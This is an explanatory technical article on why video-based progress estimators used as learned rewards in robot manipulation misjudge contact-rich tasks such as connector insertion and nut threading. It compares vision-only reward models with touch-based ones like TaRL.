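# Why camera-based progress estimators misjudge contact and fine precision in robot manipulation

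## How robots' progress is estimated from video

A progress estimator is a machine-learning model that estimates from video how far a robot has advanced through a task, usually as a number between 0 (not begun) and 1 (finished). Researchers use these numbers to train robots by trial and error, to sort recorded attempts, and to catch failures as they happen. When the task is to put a cup on a plate, an image shows nearly everything that matters. Insertion, fastening and in-hand reorientation (turning a held object with the fingers without putting it down) are harder to judge from video, because success often depends on force, slip or alignment to within a fraction of a millimetre.

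A robot may push an Ethernet plug into a port but stop just before the plastic latch snaps in. From a camera half a metre away, the plug looks fully inserted. The housing fills the opening, the gripper has stopped moving, and the cable hangs as it does at the end of every successful recording. A video model trained on such recordings may well give the scene a progress score of 0.95, even though a tug on the cable would pull the plug out. A high score for an execution that has not met the task's condition is called false credit.

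Whether a task counts as complete depends on how success is defined. *Event2Reward* (2026), a paper on learned rewards that includes three insertion tasks, requires an Ethernet connector to be fully seated in its port. For a computer's memory module, it accepts full seating even if the retaining clips have not engaged. A human operator judges success in both tasks. The same camera image of a fully seated module with open clips would count as a success under this rule but as a failure under one that required the clips to engage.

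### Why pass or fail is too little to learn from

A policy is the learned controller that turns a robot's observations into actions. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries the task and receives a number, the reward, at each step. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to raise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a long time, engineers wrote a reward formula by hand for each task, typically a distance to the target plus a test for success.

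A reward model is a learned model that scores the robot's behaviour against a description of the task. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, surveyed 114 such models and sorted them by what their output means: whether the task is done, how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, how much time or reward remains, or some combination of these. Progress estimators are the reward models that output how far along the task is.

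The obvious reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else, but a policy that never succeeds learns nothing from it. A plug that lands a centimetre to the left of the port and one that stops just short of the latch both earn 0. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a signal given only at the end cannot separate an action that advanced the task from one that changed nothing or undid earlier work. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes exploration with such a signal as prohibitively difficult in long, contact-rich tasks, where success depends on controlling contact.

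Experiments in simulation support graded scores, though they did not involve tight insertions. *ROBOREWARD* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict either plain success or progress from videos of whole episodes, then used its predictions to train policies on three simulated tasks. Policies trained with the learned progress rewards improved nearly as fast as those trained with the simulator's true success signal, while the learned success reward did clearly worse. Grades from 1 to 5 and continuous progress values worked almost equally well. These rewards arrived only once per episode, so the experiment did not test step-by-step feedback. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested step-by-step rewards on two simulated tasks, and its policies learned with two to four times better sample efficiency than policies that received only a success signal. It used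 tasks that policies can eventually learn from the success signal alone, so the gain was in learning speed.

An extra reward during the task, meant to guide learning towards the final goal, is a shaping reward. *Learning to Absorb Corrections* (2026), a system for insertion from ordinary colour images, uses a very bare form of it:

reward = (new progress − old progress) + 100 × success

Each step's progress reward is the change in the estimate, so moving from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.05 and moving back subtracts the same amount. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the last estimate minus the first, which is at most 1 on a 0-to-1 scale. The reward for success is much larger, at 100. The progress reward guides the robot during the task, but the method still needs a way to detect success.

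### Where the scores come from

The easiest way to label progress is by elapsed time. If a successful demonstration has T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, and a model learns to predict that number from the frames up to t. This requires no human annotation, but it assumes that the task advances at a constant rate. Suppose a human operator takes ten seconds to insert a plug into a socket. If the operator hovers above the socket for three of those seconds, the label rises by 0.3 even though the task hasn't advanced. If the latch snaps in during the last fifth of a second, the frame just before the snap is labeled 0.98. A model that fits the labels perfectly will therefore output 0.98 for an unlatched plug, and more training on the same labels won't correct this.

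Progress labels based on elapsed time also have the problem that a model can learn to predict them from a frame's position in the clip, without using the image. *AnyviewMeter* (2026), a reward model for several cameras, acknowledges this problem and counters it by reversing, freezing or partly rewinding many of its training clips, while each frame keeps its original label.

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method of rewinding videos to create examples of lost progress. Successful demonstrations contain no such examples, so a model trained only on them may reward failures highly. ReWiND plays a successful demonstration of T frames forward to frame i, then plays some frames backwards from there. The progress labels rise to i/T and then fall. With 100 frames, a turning point at frame 60 and 20 rewound frames, the label rises to 0.60, then falls to 0.40. If the turning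 point comes just as the gripper closes on a cup, the result looks like a grasp followed by a drop. ReWiND also pairs videos with instructions for other tasks and sets the labels there to 0, so that the score depends on the task description. To keep the network from inferring progress from frame position, it gives the network only the first frame's position.

Rewinding teaches the model about only some insertion failures. A rewound insertion looks like a plug coming out of its port, and the model learns to lower its score for that. But no successful demonstration, played forwards or backwards, shows a plug that goes in and never latches. ReWiND's training loop also relies on a human supervisor to trigger the success bonus, because the range of scores varied too much between new tasks for a fixed threshold to work.

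Instead of training a progress estimator, other researchers ask a vision-language model, a large model trained on images and text from many sources, to estimate progress. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) reports that such a model, given frames in order, tends to output steadily rising percentages for any video, good or bad. Its method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), shuffles the frames so that the percentages have to come from what each frame shows. The model receives the first frame as an anchor, because without it a video and its reverse can be equally plausible. It then receives the remaining frames in random order and gives each one a whole number from 0 to 100 for task completion. It produces the numbers one after another, with its earlier answers in view, which keeps them roughly consistent.

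Tan and colleagues changed the question from "how far?" to "better or worse, and by how much?". Their model takes a before image and an after image and returns a signed hop between −1 and 1. For a step forward, the hop is the gain divided by the distance still to go. For a step back, it is the loss divided by the distance already covered:

forward: (after − before) / (1 − before)

backward: (after − before) / before

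Going from 0.6 to 0.8 is therefore a hop of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and slipping from 0.6 to 0.3 is a hop of −0.3/0.6 = −0.5. This scaling keeps a chain of hops between 0 and 1. Errors still accumulate along a long chain, so Tan and colleagues average the chained estimate with two others, one measured directly from the start image and one back from an image of the goal. Their labels also depend less on elapsed time than t/T does. People mark the key moments that separate the sub-tasks, and each sub-task gets an equal share of the scale however long it took. A short final step such as latching could thus count as much as the whole approach, if the annotators mark it as a step.

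Robometer, the model of Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, gives each frame a progress value and a probability of success. When it receives two videos, it also predicts which one fulfils the task better. The progress target is again t/T, spread over ten bins, and the success target is 1 at the end of a good demonstration and 0 before it. The comparisons make failed attempts useful for training. Nobody knows the right progress label for frame 40 of a failed attempt, but it's easy to label the attempt as worse than a successful one. The training set has over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. Liang and colleagues report that, on recordings from unfamiliar scenes, the agreement between the model's ranking of executions and the true ranking (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect) was 0.31 with progress labels alone. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, and adding the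 failed recordings raised it to 0.64.

### What the models take in, and how researchers grade them

All of these systems rely on images and text. ReWiND and GVL read video frames and a text instruction. Robo-Dopamine adds views from several cameras, because the robot's hand or the object often blocks a single view (occlusion), and also uses images of the start and the goal. AnyviewMeter processes a fixed camera and a wrist camera jointly and also takes in each camera's position. In LeRobot, Hugging Face's robot-learning library, Robometer by default uses one camera labelled "top", one task sentence and at most eight frames. Hugging Face's documentation page, *ROBOMETER*, lists as a limitation that the model does not use contact forces or object poses. So if a latch looks the same whether or not it has snapped in, the model has no other input that would show the difference.

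Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their survey of progress rewards. They write that sparse frames and coarse score bins may miss precise alignment, unstable grasps and the early signs of a failing contact, and they recommend adding force and touch data. They base this judgement on the literature, and the survey includes no experiment to test it.

Researchers usually grade progress estimators by value-order correlation (VOC), which Ma and colleagues introduced along with GVL. It measures how closely the scores follow the time order of the frames in a successful video, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose five frames show a plug in the air, above the port, at the rim, halfway in and fully in, and a model scores them 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. From lowest to highest, the scores rank 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. Two frames are off by one place each, so Spearman's rank correlation formula gives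 1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × 24) = 0.9. If all five scores had risen in order, VOC would be 1, but a program that only counted frames would also get 1. The Robometer paper computes VOC from the raw values instead of the ranks (a Pearson correlation), which gives about 0.92 for the same five scores, so VOC figures from different papers are not always directly comparable.

### Four uses of a score

Once a score exists, it can serve quite different purposes.

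- **Selecting executions.** A program compares several attempts, or several candidate actions, and keeps the best. Only the order of the scores matters.
- **Filtering data.** A score picks the useful parts out of a pile of recordings before a policy learns from them. The Robometer team pulled the 100 best-matching segments for an instruction out of unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot and fine-tuned a policy on those.
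- **Monitoring.** The model runs during execution or over finished attempts and flags failures. On 100 recordings of seven household tasks, 70 of them failures, Robometer reached an average F1 score (which combines missed failures and false alarms) of 0.81, against 0.74 for the next best model. The tasks were things like moving a banana and folding a towel, and none involved a tight fit.
- **Shaping a policy.** The score becomes the reward in training. In one real-robot test Robometer supplied both the progress reward and the decision that an episode had succeeded, and the policy went from 20% to 85% success within 45 minutes.

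Reward shaping is the most demanding use of a progress score. According to the survey by Liang and colleagues, selection needs only an ordering, whereas in shaping a policy optimises against the reward. If unlatched plugs earn 0.95, reinforcement learning is likely to produce more of them.

### Contact, and the sensors that measure it

The plug example lacks the contact state, meaning which surfaces touch, with what force, and whether they stick, slip or jam. *TORL-VLA* (2026), a system that trains policies with touch, recorded fingertip forces that changed continuously during tasks such as flipping a latch and inserting a cup. To insert the cup, the gripper had to squeeze steadily while pressing down.

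Clearance is the gap between a part and the hole or socket that receives it. The memory-module task in *Event2Reward* has a tolerance of about 2 mm, which is generous by the standards of machined parts. Small errors matter much more as clearance shrinks. *InsertAnything* (2026), a system for precise insertion, describes how a slight sideways or rotational error leaves a peg pressing on the rim of the hole, where moving down does not insert it. A peg that does enter the hole can still jam, which means that contact forces stop it partway, and pushing harder can make the jam worse.

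Two kinds of sensor measure contact. A force/torque sensor, usually at the wrist, measures three forces and three torques (twisting forces) for everything that acts on the hand or tool. It detects that the plug has met resistance, but it adds all contacts together, so two different contacts can produce the same reading. A tactile sensor measures contact locally, on the finger or palm. The simplest ones report only contact or no contact. Others produce a depth map of the surface pressing into the finger, or a three-dimensional map of how the sensor's soft skin deforms. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) prefer the deformation map in *TaRL* because it captures both pressure and shear, the sideways pull that precedes a slip. *OmniTacTune* (2026), which adds touch to existing visual policies, uses a depth image to detect contact and tracks how far small markers in the sensor's skin move. Its training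 reward subtracts a penalty for unsafe contact.

*PredTac* (Fan and Guo, 2026) argues for predicting touch from images, partly because physical tactile sensors need extra hardware, calibration, synchronisation and maintenance. The sensors can also limit how firmly a robot grips. In *Contact Harness* (2026), where robots inserted many kinds of connector, the gripper could not hold small plugs very tightly without damaging the sensor's membrane, and some plugs slipped.

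There are three views on how to stop progress estimators from giving false credit. Wu and colleagues want to include touch or force in the reward, since a reward based only on images captures little about grasp stability or applied force. Others, including Tan and colleagues, expect most of the improvement to come from more and better-placed cameras and from training data that teaches a model to recognise fine differences, such as between a seated plug and a nearly seated one. The third view is that the robot should measure the outcome directly, for instance by tugging on the cable or testing the electrical connection, and that a progress score should never decide whether the task is done.

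## What an image leaves out during contact

Better cameras can prevent false credit only if the missing information affects the image, and during contact it may not. The force on a plug has almost no visible effect. A misalignment of a few tenths of a millimetre is often too small for the image to resolve. The relevant surface may also be hidden behind the robot's fingers or inside the hole. A closer camera helps with small misalignments, and a second camera can show what is behind the fingers, but neither can measure a force that causes no movement.

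### Force and slip

Suppose a robot presses a plug against the back of its port with 10 N, roughly the weight of a litre of water. If the plug, port and gripper have a combined stiffness of 50 N/mm, the plug moves 10/50 = 0.2 mm. These figures and the camera figures below are illustrative. Pressing twice as hard moves the plug another 0.2 mm. If a seal needs 20 N to close, that extra 0.2 mm is the only visible difference between success and failure. If the combined stiffness is ten times higher, the difference shrinks to 0.02 mm. Contact is easier to see with soft objects, such as a sponge that dents under a light push, but connectors, bearings and bolts are stiff.

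As the sideways load on a fingertip grows, the edge of the contact patch starts to slide while the middle still sticks. This early stage is called incipient slip, and the object stays in place until the middle slides too. *Learning Physical Interaction* (Shan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning with touch and force, reports that robots can detect the onset of slip from vibration, acceleration or the rate at which stress changes, but that a map of static pressure may miss it. So some tactile sensors, like cameras, can miss incipient slip.

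### Misalignments smaller than a pixel

Many vision models work on small images. If a fixed camera's view is 600 mm wide and the model receives it at 224 pixels across, each pixel covers about 2.7 mm, and a clearance of 0.5 mm is about a fifth of a pixel. A wrist camera whose view is 100 mm wide, kept at 640 pixels across, gives about 0.16 mm per pixel, so the same clearance spans about three pixels.

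| Quantity | Size | Fixed view (600 mm, 224 pixels) | Wrist view (100 mm, 640 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of the memory-module task in *Event2Reward* | 2 mm | 0.7 pixel | 13 pixels |
| Illustrative clearance | 0.5 mm | 0.2 pixel | 3 pixels |
| Movement under a 10 N push | 0.2 mm | 0.07 pixel | 1.3 pixels |
| Very tight industrial fit | 0.02 mm | 0.007 pixel | 0.13 pixel |

The smaller clearances in the table are realistic. *Accurate Pose Estimation Using Contact Manifold Sampling for Safe Peg-in-Hole Insertion* (2025) used pegs with industrial shapes and clearances between 0.1 and 1.0 mm. *Compare Contact Model-based Control and Contact Model-free Learning* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2019), a survey of peg insertion, gives 0.02 to 0.2 mm as typical of high-precision work. The robot's own position sensing and control are also limited at this scale. According to *Fast Skill Learning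 for Variable Compliance Robotic Assembly* (2019), their uncertainty is generally larger than the clearance.

A dark edge that shifts by a fifth of a pixel still changes the brightness of the pixels along it by about a fifth of the contrast between the two sides. Software that averages along a long, sharp, well-lit edge can therefore locate it to within less than a pixel. Glare on metal, video compression and a moving camera make this harder, and a short edge, such as the rim of a small connector, leaves few pixels to average.

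Some experimental evidence comes from policies rather than reward models. In *ReTac-ACT* (Ruan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed robot inserted steel pegs at clearances from 3 mm down to 0.1 mm. It had three 480 × 640 pixel cameras, two of them on its wrists. As the clearance shrank, the success rates of two camera-only policies fell, from 40% to 15% for ACT, a widely used policy that learns from demonstrations, and from 20% to 0% for the other. The success rate of the paper's new policy, which also used touch, fell only from 90% to 80%.

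Ruan and colleagues blame both occlusion and limited image resolution. The gripper presumably blocks about as much of the view at 3 mm as at 0.1 mm, so the drop in success looks more like a problem of precision, although a tight hole is also mechanically harder to enter. The camera-only policies had trouble well before the peg reached the hole. ACT failed to grasp the peg in 40% of trials at every clearance. When it did grasp the peg, it completed the task in about 67% of trials at 3 mm and 25% at 0.1 mm. The main comparison had only 20 trials per method. Adding a touch sensor was not enough on its own. Two variants of the new policy that had touch but combined it with vision less well succeeded in only 5% of trials at 3 mm, far below camera-only ACT.

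### Hidden surfaces

If a gripper blocks one camera's view of a plug, a camera on the other side may have a clear view. Once a peg has entered its hole, however, the contact points lie between two solid parts, where no outside camera can see them. A camera-based estimator can then use only what remains visible. This can work well for depth, because the length of peg above the rim shows how much has gone in.

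Judging the hidden part of a scene from the visible part works less well when the two can move independently. A gripper may be exactly where it should be while the object it holds has turned between its fingertips. *Towards Generalized Robot Assembly through Compliance-Enabled Contact Formations* (2023) describes a robot hand in which fingertip slip gradually tilts the peg during insertion. The robot uses a camera in its palm to track a marker on the peg, measures the tilt, and corrects it. A camera can therefore reveal a hidden misalignment if it is in the right place and someone has prepared the object. Those conditions are easier to meet in a laboratory than in a kitchen.

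Engineers knew about both geometric problems long before anyone trained progress estimators. In *Rigid Part Mating*, a set of lecture notes on mechanical assembly, Whitney (2004) considers sensing alignment errors directly from their geometry, but objects that the errors are "small and usually obscured".

### Why identical images get identical scores

Suppose a seated plug and an unlatched one produce the same frames from the start of the episode to the present. A model that receives only those frames must give both plugs the same score, because the same input produces the same output. This is true regardless of the model's size or how much data it was trained on.

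Training determines what that score will be. Say that a seated plug deserves 1.0 and an unlatched one 0.7, and that among the training examples with these frames, 80% are seated and 20% are not. If the model outputs s, its mean squared error is

0.8 × (s − 1.0)² + 0.2 × (s − 0.7)²

The mean squared error is smallest where its slope is zero. Solving 0.8 × (s − 1.0) + 0.2 × (s − 0.7) = 0 gives s = 0.94, the average of the two correct scores weighted by how often each occurs. That score is 0.06 too low for the seated plug and 0.24 too high for the unlatched one. The remaining mean squared error is 0.0144, and further training on the same kind of images cannot reduce it.

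Other training objectives lead to different predictions for the same ambiguous image. A model that minimises absolute error learns the median, which here is 1.0, so it scores the unlatched plug as fully complete. A model that divides the scale into bins, as Robometer does, could in principle put 80% of its probability on the top bin and 20% on a lower one. This would preserve the uncertainty, but averaging the bins into a single score would hide it.

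Training only on successful demonstrations pushes the score towards 1.0. If a fraction p of the matching examples are unlatched, the best score is 1 − 0.3p. That gives 0.94 when p is 20%, 0.985 when it is 5%, and 1.0 when it is zero. The unlatched moments within successful demonstrations hardly lower the score, because their elapsed-time labels are already close to 1.

The average is also correct only for the mix of cases in the training data. If a policy later leaves half of its plugs unlatched, the correct average falls to 0.85, but the model still outputs 0.94.

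Real images of the two states seldom match exactly, and even a weak visual cue helps a little. With the same values of 0.7 for an unlatched plug and 1.0 for a seated one, the best score is 0.7 + 0.3 × P, where P is the probability that the plug is seated, given the images. Suppose 80% of plugs are seated, and a thin shadow appears at the rim of 60% of unlatched plugs and 20% of seated ones. When the shadow is present, P is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.12), or about 0.57, and the score is 0.87. When it is absent, the score is 0.97. The scores for the two groups of images differ by about 0.10, while the values of the two states differ by 0.30.

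Earlier frames can supply better cues. The cable may jerk as the latch snaps in, or the plug may stop visibly sooner than usual. The model benefits only if it receives the frames that show these cues. Eight frames spread evenly over a ten-second recording are about 1.4 seconds apart, so they would miss a 0.2-second jerk about six times out of seven. A lasting change of position is easier to catch if it is large enough to resolve. Later motion can also help. If the gripper backs away without letting go, an unlatched plug comes with it.

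Fan and Guo observe that during USB insertion, the same wrist-camera view can occur with no contact, contact at the edge or partial seating. They trained a model on real touch readings to estimate the current ones from a short history of wrist images and robot states, such as joint positions. On a real robot, they compared three policies on USB insertion, pulling out a barbed part and turning a valve, with 30 trials per task. A policy with only the current image and robot state succeeded in 21.1% of trials on average. Adding the predicted touch readings raised this to 70.0%, close to the 72.2% with measured readings.

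The contact state can therefore sometimes be recovered even when a single image is ambiguous. But the result does not show that images alone would be enough, because the model also had the history of the robot's movements, which most progress estimators do not receive. If a plug stops half a millimetre short, the gripper is half a millimetre too high, and the joint positions may show this better than the image does.

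### Inserting a peg

The mechanics of insertion show where identical images are likely. Whitney divides insertion into five phases. The peg approaches the hole, slides down the chamfer (the bevelled edge at the mouth), and then touches the wall at one point. If it is tilted, it soon touches at two points, with its tip against one side of the hole and its flank against the opposite rim. Finally it straightens and lies along the wall. A peg that misses the chamfer rests on the rim instead. In the fixed view from the earlier example, it differs from a peg 1 mm inside the hole by less than half a pixel.

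During two-point contact, depth and tilt are linked. If D is the diameter of the hole, d that of the peg and c = (D − d)/D the relative clearance, then the depth l and the tilt θ, in radians, satisfy

l/D = c/θ

approximately. Take a 9.9 mm peg in a 10 mm hole, so that c is 0.01. At a depth of 5 mm it can tilt by 0.02 radians, or just over one degree. If 40 mm of the peg sticks out, its top leans about 0.8 mm to the side. That is 0.3 pixel in the fixed view and about 5 pixels in the wrist view, so a well-placed wrist camera could measure the tilt.

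Whitney showed in 1982 that jamming depends on the direction of the applied forces, so the peg's tilt alone does not determine whether it will move. Xu and colleagues describe the forces and moments in a jam as "in the wrong proportions". Suppose the robot pushes sideways with 20 N while the peg touches one wall, and the coefficient of friction is 0.3. Friction can then resist with up to 0.3 × 20 = 6 N. If the robot pushes down with 10 N, the peg slides in. If it pushes down with 5 N, the peg jams in the same position and at the same angle. Pushing harder in the same direction doesn't help, because the sideways force and the friction grow along with the downward force.

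When the peg touches the hole at two points, twisting matters as well. Whitney therefore plots two ratios, sideways force to downward force and twisting moment to downward force, and marks the region of the plot where the peg can move. This region grows as the peg goes deeper, so a peg near the mouth of the hole tolerates the least error.

A peg can also wedge, which means that it and the hole squeeze each other so firmly that friction locks them together. Lan, Castellani and colleagues (2023), in *On the correctness of using two-dimensional representations*, explain that a wedged peg stays stuck after the robot stops pushing, and that in severe cases it cannot move further without damaging the parts. In Whitney's analysis, wedging is possible only if the depth is at most μd, where μ is the coefficient of friction. At two-point contact, this amounts to a tilt of at least c/μ. For the 9.9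 mm peg with friction of 0.3, the limits are a depth of about 3 mm and a tilt of about 1.9 degrees. Wedging within these limits also requires a force that deforms the peg and the hole, according to *On disengaging a peg from a hole*, a thesis on wedged parts.

A peg 3 mm deep and tilted by two degrees may be free, jammed or wedged. An image-only estimator will probably give all three the same progress score, which would be correct as a measure of depth. But the robot can carry on only if the peg is free. If the peg is jammed, the robot must change the direction of its push, and if it is wedged, the robot must break the lock between the parts.

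Lan and colleagues question Whitney's two-dimensional analysis of the peg and hole because a real peg is seldom tilted and shifted in the same plane. They prove that the analysis locates the two contact points correctly, but argue that it can get the forces wrong. It can therefore predict a jam that does not happen or miss one that does, and it overstates the range in which wedging is possible. Their argument about the forces is qualitative, and they did not test it on a robot.

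Some jams are easy to see. In *Autonomous Industrial Assembly using Force, Torque, and RGB-D sensing*, Watson, Miller and Correll (2020) had a robot lower a bearing into a 36 mm hole with a tolerance of 0.2 mm. The bearing jammed in 7 of 20 attempts, and pressing down afterwards seated it in one of those seven. They write that failure was immediately apparent, because the bearing's lower edge had either cleared the edge of the hole or not. A camera-based estimator could probably learn to recognise that. In another task, a pulley counted as mounted only if it rested on a base plate and turned freely on its shaft, and a still image cannot show whether it turns. In all seven failed pulley trials, the pulley had tilted between the robot's fingers, and the robot could not sense the tilt.

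When a peg reaches the bottom of a hole, other measurements may be more informative than the camera image. The robot in *Towards Generalized Robot Assembly through Compliance-Enabled Contact Formations* checks for a sharp rise in vertical force, though its fingertips can cause the same rise by touching the surface around the hole. *Accurate Pose Estimation Using Contact Manifold Sampling for Safe Peg-in-Hole Insertion* counts an insertion as successful if the peg's final height is within a set distance of the correct height. That robot held the peg in a rigid mount, so the peg could not slip as it can between fingers.

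### Threading a nut

A nut has to land level on the bolt, catch the thread, run down and tighten. Cameras are most useful while the nut runs down, but even then it moves very little in the image. On a 12 mm bolt with the standard coarse thread, each full turn lowers the nut by 1.75 mm, so six turns lower it by 10.5 mm, or about four pixels even in the fixed view.

If a nut catches the thread at an angle at the start, it is cross-threaded, and turning it further damages the thread. If a nut 18 mm wide is tilted by two degrees, one edge sits about 0.6 mm higher than the other. This difference covers less than a quarter of a pixel in the fixed camera's view. It would cover four pixels in the wrist camera's view, unless the fingers covered the nut.

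Torque is what matters at the end of tightening a nut. Once the nut has met the plate, turning it further mostly stretches the bolt and compresses the parts. The rotation is visible in continuous video, but a hexagonal nut looks the same after every 60 degrees, so in sparse frames it may seem not to have turned at all. The thread lowers the nut by only 0.3 mm over those 60 degrees.

Watson and colleagues programmed their robot to turn the nut until the torque at the wrist reached a limit. They note that the robot should reach this limit whether the nut has met the plate or has cross-threaded, so the torque reading is ambiguous too. No nut cross-threaded in their trials. The robot completed 7 of 20 attempts, and most failures happened earlier, when the nut tilted in the fingers and fell off the bolt on release. Sometimes the fingers rubbed against the plate hard enough to reach the torque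 limit. Watson and colleagues did not require any particular tightness for success, but in a task that does, one nut can pass and another in the same position can fail because it is too loose or too tight.

### Turning an object in the hand

When a robot hand reorients a cube, it repeatedly lifts one finger, moves that finger and grips again while the other fingers keep the cube from falling. To judge progress, a model needs at least the cube's pose (its position and orientation), but the fingers always cover part of the cube, and the covered part keeps changing.

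Suresh, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural feels with neural fields*, measured how much occlusion matters for NeuralFeels, their software for tracking objects in the hand. Their robot hand had tactile sensors in its fingertips, each with a small internal camera that filmed a soft gel as it deformed. A fixed camera recorded colour and depth. For the occlusion study, they simulated a hand turning a Rubik's cube and recorded the same sequence from 200 virtual cameras spread over a sphere with a radius of half a metre. The software knew the cube's shape and received perfect outlines of its visible part. For each view, they tracked the cube once with the camera alone and once with touch added. Touch improved tracking by 21.2% on average, and by up to 94.1% in heavily occluded views. The views from beneath the hand were the most occluded.

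With a well-placed camera, the benefit was less consistent. For objects of known shape, touch reduced the average pose error by 22.29% in simulation but by only 3.9% on the real robot, where contacts were less pronounced. When the software had to estimate an object's shape during tracking, the improvement on the real robot was 26.6%. Touch helped most when the view was poor or the object unfamiliar. The experiments are several years old and tested a pose tracker rather than a progress estimator, so these percentages do not apply to current reward models.

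The ground truth for the real-robot figures also comes from cameras. Suresh and colleagues could not use motion capture because it would have got in the way of the hand and blocked the view. They added two cameras, supplied the object's exact shape, and treated the resulting pose estimate as correct. They evidently trusted several unobstructed views to locate an object well, which supports adding cameras where there is room.

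Their error measure does not count some mistakes that would matter in a reorientation task. It averages the distance from points on the object in its true pose to the nearest points in the estimated pose. A cube fills the same space after a quarter turn, so an estimate that is off by a quarter turn would have zero error. If the task is to turn the red face up, that quarter turn can determine whether the task has succeeded. The colours would show which way the cube is turned if the fingers left enough of them visible.

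Even a perfect pose estimate doesn't show how secure the grip is. A cube in the right orientation may already be starting to slip, but it looks as still as a firmly held one until the last part of the contact patch gives way.

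## The case for putting touch in the reward

Researchers who want touch in the reward accept that a reward learned from video can guide a robot to the right place, because a camera shows where the gripper, the part and the hole are. Once the robot makes contact, success also depends on a firm grasp and force in the right direction. Wu, Chang and colleagues, who built the touch-based reward model TaRL, call these physical goals. Tactile sensors register both, and their readings don't depend on where the object is in the scene. *TORL-VLA* lists partial insertion, a latch that has not fully engaged, and excessive grip force as conditions that similar-looking states can hide.

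Some researchers who build vision-only reward models agree that this gap exists. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one successful demonstration as a reference. Its model finds the reference clip that best matches a short clip of the robot's latest movements, and uses that clip's position in the demonstration to measure progress. The policy gets a reward only if the match is confident and the progress is higher than before. This filter works against failures that look unfamiliar, but an unlatched plug that looks latched would match the end of the reference and pass the filter.

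Yang and colleagues list this problem among their limitations. They write that small changes in contact, grasp stability, force and slight deformation can all decide success but remain ambiguous in colour images, and they suggest adding depth or tactile sensing. Their real-robot tasks were opening a drawer, picking up an eraser, handing over an object and folding clothes, none of which involves a tight fit. Their statement is therefore a judgement, as they did not measure how often contact misleads their model.

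### How TaRL turns touch into a score

TaRL is essentially ReWiND, the camera-based estimator by Zhang and colleagues, with touch in place of video. Wu, Chang and colleagues kept ReWiND's architecture and most of its training method so that any difference in the results would come from the sensor.

The robot has two fingers, each with a tactile sensor that outputs a deformation map. The map has three numbers per point for how far the point has moved inwards and sideways.

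At each step of an attempt, TaRL takes 16 moments spread evenly over the recording so far. If fewer than 16 exist, it repeats the latest one. A small convolutional network, a type commonly used for images, condenses each finger's map into a list of numbers and joins the two lists. A transformer, a network that relates the items of a sequence to one another, then processes the 16 joined lists. It is causal, so its output for any moment depends only on that moment and earlier ones. The final layer converts each output into a number between 0 and 1, and the number for the latest moment is the current progress score.

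The training loss adds up the squared errors on three kinds of recording, each with its own target:

- In a successful attempt of T steps, the target at step t is t/T.
- In a recording rewound from step i, as in ReWiND, the target after t backward steps is (i − t)/T.
- In a failed attempt, the target is 0 at every step.

Before the maps enter the network, the software divides them all by the largest displacement in the 16 samples. Wu, Chang and colleagues do this so that the model responds to the pattern of contact over time rather than to its strength, which can vary greatly between attempts and objects.

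Once trained, TaRL stays fixed while a policy learns from the combined reward

total = task reward + α × touch score + β × video score

In most of the simulated tasks α is 0.175, so a touch score of 0.8 adds 0.14 to the reward for that step. The video term is switched off (β = 0) except in tests of the two scores together. The formula adds the score at every step rather than the change in score, so a policy risks learning to collect reward by staying in a high-scoring state.

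### Results in simulation and on a real robot

Wu, Chang and colleagues simulated four tasks: placing a box, inserting a peg, assembling gears and threading a nut. The last three come from a benchmark where the robot starts with the part in its gripper. The team instead put the part on the table, so the robot had to grasp it first and a poor grasp could ruin the rest of the attempt.

For each task, TaRL learned from 200 successful and 800 failed attempts, all with the object in the same position. The attempts came from policies at different stages of reinforcement learning, so some policy already had to succeed at the task before TaRL could learn to score it. New policies then learned the task with the object in other positions. The task reward covered reaching, lifting, transporting and placing, but by design had no term for a stable grasp or precise contact.

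With TaRL, policies learned faster and reached higher success rates on most tasks. The largest gain was in nut threading, where success rose from 34% to 56%, averaged over three training runs. TaRL's scores were also much higher for 50 successful recordings than for 150 failed ones, all kept out of training, and this held for object positions that were not in its training data.

The real-robot experiments used a small, inexpensive arm and two tasks, picking up a cube and inserting a peg. To train TaRL, an operator steered the arm through 40 successful and 40 failed attempts per task. The policies then learned offline, using only recordings of another 90 successes and 90 failures at different positions. A person marked which attempts had succeeded, and TaRL scored every step.

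Policies trained only on the human marks picked up the cube in 37% of trials, and adding TaRL's scores raised this to 97%. For the peg, pickup improved by 45 percentage points but insertion by only 10. A robot can't insert a peg it hasn't picked up, so some of those 10 points may come from better grasping.

Peg insertion is the closest of these tests to the unlatched plug problem, and it showed the smallest benefit. The larger gains were in grasping, where even a simple touch signal shows whether the fingers hold something. The real-robot comparison also didn't include a video-based reward, and any graded score might have helped policies that otherwise had only a success mark at the end of each recording. Because the recordings were fixed, the policies had no chance to seek out states that TaRL scores too highly.

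### Touch and video compared

In one successful simulated gear assembly, ReWiND's video-based score rose quickly, then flattened as soon as the gripper reached the target's position, before the task was complete. That plateau would be expected if the remaining steps look alike. TaRL's score kept rising until the robot succeeded.

That comparison rests on a single trajectory, however, and a smooth rise can be misleading. Both models learned from labels based on elapsed time, so a program that only counted frames would also have produced a smooth rise. TaRL's low scores for failed attempts suggest that it does more than track elapsed time, but they don't show that each increase during the gear assembly corresponded to a real advance in the contact state. Establishing that would require comparing the score with the actual depth and engagement of the gears over many attempts, including some that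 stalled partway.

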